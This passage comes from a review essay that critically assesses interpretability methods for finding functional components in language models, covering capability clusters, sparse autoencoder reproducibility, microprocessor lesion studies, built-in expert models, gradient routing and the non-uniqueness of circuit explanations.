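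Sun and colleagues also matched clusters across models by their descriptions. Human raters judged 100 matched pairs from the two Gemma models and found 53 identical, 24 partly similar and 21 different, with no majority on the other two. In comparisons across all three models, the activity of matched clusters also corresponded better than that of random pairs. This is reasonable evidence that the models respond to similar kinds of text, but weaker evidence that they share an organisation, because each cluster had hundreds of possible partners and many descriptions are very broad.

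The clusters' activity in Gemma2-2B predicted brain responses in people listening to a story with an average correlation of .407, compared with .367 for the model's ordinary activations, using 270 numbers instead of 2,304. Adjusting a few clusters also raised the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. These results support a version of the summary claim, since a short list of clusters compresses the activations and predicts other things. But neither result depends on how the clusters are labelled.

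### Linking clusters to capabilities

Sun and colleagues collected the 45 capabilities from 5,683 papers on language models, along with the benchmarks those papers used to measure them. Half of the score linking a cluster to a capability is the similarity between their written descriptions. The other half combines how active the cluster is on the capability's benchmarks with how much changing its activity affects the model's answers.

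A link can arise just because two descriptions are similar. Three of the five clusters most closely linked to "bias mitigation" in Gemma2-2B have "bias" in their names, but a cluster that responds to biased language may do nothing to mitigate bias.

The main evidence for the links comes from suppressing clusters and measuring the drop in the log probability of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens. The researchers compared closely linked clusters with unrelated ones, and also made the reverse comparison, between capabilities closely linked to a cluster and unrelated capabilities. These are the results for the top-ranked links, with the equivalent fall in a typical token's probability in brackets:

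| Model | Comparison | Linked | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-IT | Clusters | .110 (10%) | .034 (3%) |
| Gemma2-9B-IT | Capabilities | .154 (14%) | .086 (8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clusters | 1.082 (66%) | .172 (16%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Capabilities | .540 (42%) | .154 (14%) |

For Gemma2-2B, the paper's text gives only *t*-values. For clusters, these range from 2.75 to 3.92 with 35 pairs, which implies an average difference of about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations.

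Suppressing linked clusters causes larger losses in all three models, and the difference is substantial in Llama. However, the score used to create the links already included the effect of suppression, so this result shows at best that the effect is repeatable. Links based only on activity or descriptions would give a fairer test.

The reverse comparison is a closer test of the component claim because it measures whether other abilities are spared, but its results were weaker. Sun and colleagues repeated it for the top-ranked, top-two and top-three links, and three of the six differences in the two larger models were not significant. In Llama's top-three comparison, the loss was 1.641 for linked capabilities and 1.143 for unrelated ones, so most of the damage was common to both.

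The suppression method may be one reason. For every feature in a cluster, the researchers subtracted its direction multiplied by the largest activation they had seen for it anywhere, even if the feature was inactive on the current text. This is a much harsher change than setting the feature to zero, so Hanna and colleagues' objection to zeroing applies even more strongly. Clusters in Gemma2-2B also range from 19 to 577 features, and suppressing a large cluster disturbs the activations far more than suppressing a small one, so controls of equal size would help.

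### Several names for one set of clusters

"Code generation" and "programming" are separate capabilities on the list, but in Gemma2-2B they have the same top five clusters in the same order. Both are based on a single benchmark, HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, so only the wording of their definitions could make their clusters differ. One of the five clusters concerns algorithms, but the others are not obviously about code and have names such as "Modular Arithmetic Reasoner" and "Veracity-Check Module".

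Other capabilities overlap in the same way:

| Capabilities | Top clusters they share in Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|
| Code generation, programming | All five |
| Few-shot, zero-shot, prompt and contextual learning, generalization | All five |
| Judgment, verification | All five |
| Knowledge recall, extraction and integration, information retrieval | Three of five |

The second row is the strangest, because nothing in the data distinguishes few-shot learning (doing a new task after seeing a few examples) from zero-shot learning (doing it after seeing none). Both are based on the same multiple-choice exam questions, and the clusters they share are mostly named for retrieving facts and selecting answers. Those clusters may well help the model answer exam questions.

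The 45 names therefore correspond to at most 39 different sets of top five clusters. The study never measured programming and code generation separately, so this doesn't prove that they are one capability. Separate benchmarks for finding bugs and writing new programs might reveal different clusters. Asking the same exam questions with and without examples might do so for few-shot and zero-shot learning.

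Even if two capabilities fall into different clusters, researchers would still need ablation to show that they are separate components. A model might use the same machinery to add numbers in a story about shopping and in a formula, while the surrounding words activate different features.

Sun and colleagues describe the capabilities in NeuroCogMap as "distributed functional constructs rather than localized modules", a more modest claim than the word "map" suggests. Capabilities defined this way can share clusters without contradicting the claim. But then a capability's place on the map mostly reflects which benchmarks the literature uses to measure it.

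### Would the same features appear again?

If a cluster is a real part of the model, it should appear again when someone repeats the analysis with a different autoencoder, just as the human language network appears with different localizers.

Individual features often fail this test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. Agreement also depended on the type of autoencoder. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

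Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, and this held across models, layers and dictionary sizes. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. Yet the small region of activation space they covered was reproducible, though different runs divided it up differently.

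For example, one autoencoder might cover a flat plane with four features pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another might cover it with features at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Each feature has a cosine similarity of only .71 with its nearest counterparts (1 would be a perfect match), although both sets cover the same plane. The problem resembles factor indeterminacy, in which several versions of a factor fit the same test scores equally well. The plane is a better candidate for a component than any of the eight features, because removing it would have the same effect whichever autoencoder found it.

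*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional performance does not guarantee that an autoencoder's features are reproducible.

Sun and colleagues tested the stability of their clusters in a more limited way. They repeated the clustering with 16 combinations of settings and found an average overlap of .786, using the same index as Kristanto's anatomical study. But 24 of the 120 comparisons were between runs that differed only in how long the algorithm ran, which had almost no effect on the clusters. When the runs also differed in how much detail the feature profiles kept, the average overlap was .733. Two clusters of equal size with that overlap share about 85% of their features. This is good agreement, but every run used the same features from the same autoencoders.

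The clusters could be more stable than single features. Features that divide up the same plane may respond to similar sentences and so end up in the same cluster, and the 3% cut-off removes many of the rare features that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be unreliable. Training new autoencoders and repeating the whole procedure would test this.

### UniCog

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *UniCog*, also looked for abilities in a sparse set of dimensions, but they fitted the dimensions to the text that models generate. They trained two copies of a half-billion-parameter language model on about 860,000 mathematical solutions. One copy turns each sentence into a list of 14,336 numbers, with at most 512 of them active, and the other is trained to reproduce the sentence from that list.

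Liu and colleagues then used this system to analyse solutions by six larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The problems came in variants, such as a paraphrase, a version with a missing condition and one that required working backwards. They treated each variant as a separate ability. Any two variants shared 82–97% of their active dimensions, whereas mathematical solutions and Wikipedia text shared 53%, and about 4% would be expected by chance. The unshared dimensions identified the variant with a precision of .72. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shared core of reasoning with small additions for each ability.

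The shared core may mostly reflect shared subject matter. A problem and its paraphrase involve the same numbers, objects and steps, so their solutions should look alike to any system that reads them. The "abilities" are also much more alike than abilities such as arithmetic and understanding irony. Liu and colleagues accept that a variant may draw on several abilities and that the numbering of the dimensions can change between training runs.

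A more basic problem is that the dimensions belong to the small model. Liu and colleagues argue that it imitates the larger models closely enough to stand in for them, and report a divergence of about 1.6 between its predictions and Qwen3-8B's. If they used natural logarithms, one model typically gives a token about five times the probability the other does, which is not especially close. Even if the small model imitated the larger models' text perfectly, it could produce that text differently.

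The dimensions can still help choose among a model's answers. Their average activation was 1.1 to 2 times as strong for wrong solutions as for correct ones, so Liu and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem and gave more weight to those with weaker activations. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 46.0% to 53.5%. Taking the most common answer gave 49.2%, and giving more weight to longer solutions gave 50.6%.

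All of this happens after the larger model has finished writing. Liu and colleagues never change its activations, and they suggest steering the model during generation as future work. UniCog therefore does not test the component claim for GPT-4o or any other model it analyses.

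## Tests on systems whose parts are known

Nobody has an independent list of the parts of a brain or an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether a selective lesion or a matching cluster has identified a real part. Researchers can test that inference on a computer chip, whose parts engineers understand completely, and on networks they have trained to keep certain abilities in certain places.

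### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. The simulated processor had 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) and ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

For the lesion study, they jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but the error is trivial:

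| Games that fail when one transistor is jammed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

The usual reasoning would wrongly treat the 186 transistors in the second row as parts for particular games. If one is essential only to Donkey Kong and another only to Space Invaders, the two even form a double dissociation. But transistors make up logic gates, gates make up circuits such as adders, and any game can use those circuits. The console runs Donkey Kong because of the game's program, which is stored outside the processor.

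A transistor can be essential to one game only because that game's start-up needs an operation that the other two don't. Jonas and Kording therefore call the result "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games. Their measure of failure is also crude, since it counts damage that ruins a game after the first frame as harmless. A transistor stuck on can also send wrong signals to undamaged circuits, much as misleading activations did in the ablations by Han and colleagues.

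Methods that look for patterns without damaging anything had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting it. A probe of an AI model could mislead researchers in the same way. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. Two components closely followed the chip's clock signals and another followed the signal for reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they explain little about how the chip runs a game.

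Games may be a poor choice of behaviour for this test, because each one uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But they point out that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain. Isolating an operation is easier in a language model, where a pair of sums such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 comes much closer to doing so than starting a game does.

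A single transistor may also be the wrong level of description. Human lesion studies concern regions containing huge numbers of neurons, and damaging a whole adder might reveal more than damaging one of its switches. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging something as large as the console's graphics chip could roughly separate functions, but deny that this would amount to understanding. The component claim doesn't require that kind of understanding, so the objection about level has some force. But larger lesions would not solve the whole problem, because if only one of the three games needed the adder, the entire adder would look like a part for that game.

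### A language model with four built-in experts

The processor shows that lesions can suggest parts that don't exist. Researchers can also use a network built with separate parts to test whether the usual methods find those parts. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made such networks from five language models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Several of them had helped adapt the brain localizer to language models.

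The model has four copies of every layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one of them. The experts are for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, and each corresponds to a network in the human brain, such as the multiple-demand network for logic.

The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers, in which another language model, GPT-4o, had assigned each sentence to one expert. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained everything together on 939,000 examples and let the router choose the experts. The experts largely stayed specialised through this last stage, although the labelled answers made up only about 0.3% of the examples.

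Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, whereas removing the social expert slightly increased it. On broader benchmarks, however, some groups of tasks relied on several experts. In an earlier version of the paper, removing the world-knowledge expert also harmed social tasks. GPT-4o had sorted those tasks into domains, so some of the mismatches between experts and tasks may be sorting errors.

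Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, and in the earlier version they usually fell to chance level. The router sends most tokens to this expert in the early layers, whatever the topic. So a part can be specialised for language and still fail the requirement that removing it spares other abilities, at least when every test is in words. The same could be true of the language units in ordinary models.

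AlKhamissi and colleagues then used their localizers to look for the experts. The multiple-demand localizer mostly selected units in the logic expert, as it should. The language localizer selected more units from the language expert in early layers, but more from the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The social localizer was poor at finding the social expert, although it did better in the larger of the two main models. The researchers suggest that this localizer's ten pairs of stories are too few.

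These results make the earlier failures to find social units in ordinary models less informative, because the same localizer can miss a part that researchers deliberately built into a model. However, the researchers know only which sentences they used to train the social expert, not exactly what it learned, so the localizer's stories about false beliefs may test something the expert never specialised in.

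### Gradient routing

Researchers can also create separate parts by controlling which weights learn from which data. Training normally adjusts all of a network's weights using gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the loss (the network's prediction error). Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that blocks some of these gradients:

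$$\frac{\tilde{\partial}L}{\tilde{\partial}v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial}L}{\tilde{\partial}u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *v* is a unit, and the sum covers every unit *u* that receives *v*'s output. The researchers set each α separately for different kinds of data. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the gradient from passing back through that connection. The tildes mark gradients that include these choices. Every unit still helps to process each example, because the method changes only what the network learns from it.

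In a simple demonstration, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the other 16. A separate network that received only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same image for all of 0–4. This separation doesn't happen by default. An ordinary network trained on only one group of digits produced numbers that still allowed good reconstructions of the other group.

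The researchers also trained a language model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated those neurons. They then retrained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text and for up to 20 steps on two virology passages. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with before the ablation, with the equivalent fall in a typical token's probability in brackets:

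| Text | Right after ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 (81%) | 0.182 (17%) |
| Virology, excluding the routed words | 1.638 (81%) | 0.171 (16%) |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 (86%) | 0.032 (3%) |

Right after the ablation, the model had lost more of its ability to predict ordinary text than virology text, even though the researchers had directed virology to those neurons. The damage looked selective only after retraining. An ablation that harms everything therefore doesn't rule out a specialised part, because the rest of the network may need to adjust to the loss. Human lesion studies partly allow for this, since researchers usually test patients months or years after the injury.

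Retraining makes the result harder to interpret, though. Training on ordinary text helps most with ordinary text, so some of the difference might appear whichever neurons the researchers removed. They could measure how much by removing random neurons from a model and retraining it the same way.

A routed part can also learn more than researchers intend. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers the model keeps for each token. That number also became linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption, and suggest that once a region has learned something useful for related text, the model gains less from learning it again elsewhere. Absorption helps researchers remove a dangerous ability when they have labelled only some of the relevant data. But it also means that researchers can know where they sent the data without knowing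 everything the region learned to do.

Later methods are designed to make removal cleaner. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets the designated parameters to zero whenever the model trains on ordinary data, so the model learns to work without them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar approach for models with many experts, in which ordinary text never reaches the removable ones. However, separation can limit the specialised ability. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), letting specialised data also update the shared core of the model improved that ability but made it less separate. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to work without any particular part, so abilities learned that way may be much harder to remove cleanly.

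### Several explanations for one network

Even complete access to a network may not reveal which part is responsible for a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two internal units, A and B. Both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

| Intervention | Output when input is 0 | Output when input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
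| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A alone is a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, and so is unit B alone. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't help. Lesioning one unit at a time is even more misleading, since it suggests that neither matters. The last two rows show that setting either unit to 1 changes the output when the input is 0, so a correct explanation has to include both.

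Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a slightly larger network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this, for example, by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for 1,0 and 0,1.

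The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number. This is encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, though the networks trained on several functions still had many interpretations.

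Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and helps to control what a network does. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply is a good defence of using circuits as tools, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular set of neurons is the part responsible for an ability, because an equally good circuit may use different neurons.

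The problem also occurs in larger networks, though tiny ones might exaggerate it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The model's confidence may also matter, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

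Hanna and colleagues found low overlap between circuits for different language tasks. If two equally good circuits for the same task can have little in common, low overlap between tasks doesn't show that the tasks use different mechanisms. Researchers would first need to know how much the circuits overlap when they repeat the search on a single task with different examples or settings.

### Mappings that are too flexible

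Researchers who start with an algorithm need a mapping between its steps and the network's activations. To test a mapping, they run the network on two inputs, replace part of the activations from the first with the corresponding part from the second, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The mapping determines whether that part is a set of neurons, a direction in the activations, or something much more complicated.

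*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task will perfectly match any network that solves it. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it.

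The reason is that if every input produces its own pattern of activations, a flexible mapping can identify the input from its pattern and assign the value the algorithm would have at that step. After researchers replace that value, the mapping can convert the result into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers want to attribute to the network.

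Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm checks whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models, even models with random weights that could not do the task.

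Two further results suggest how to guard against this. The flexible mapping failed when the researchers trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, so it had not captured a general rule. When they allowed only linear mappings, the match with the algorithm improved roughly as the model did during training, and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Linear mappings are not completely reliable, since they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly. Some networks may also store information in ways that a linear mapping would miss.

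Qin and colleagues' experiments on family relationships hold up well by this standard, because the researchers didn't train a mapping to produce the desired answers, and their changes also worked in new prompts.

### Choosing tasks and controls

Three games are too few to show that damage is selective. Suppose a circuit performs an operation that one program in five needs. If researchers test three programs, there is about a 38% chance (3 × .2 × .8²) that exactly one of them needs the operation, which would make damage to the circuit look selective. With 20 programs, the chance falls to about 6%. The programs have to differ, though, because 20 versions of Donkey Kong would probably all need the same operations.

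Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, a clear improvement on three games. Ablating neurons chosen using one task affected other tasks in the same domain much more than tasks in other domains. A transistor needed for only one game could not pass this test, but an adder could if most of the tasks in one domain involved sums. Researchers could check for this by writing new tasks after choosing the neurons, such as a social story that requires addition and a logic puzzle without numbers. If ablation lowered performance on the story but not on the puzzle, "formal reasoning" would be the wrong name for what those neurons do.

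Before applying a method to an ordinary model, researchers could also try it on one with built-in experts to see how often it misses parts that exist. They could also try it on a model with random weights to see how often it finds parts for abilities that the model doesn't have.
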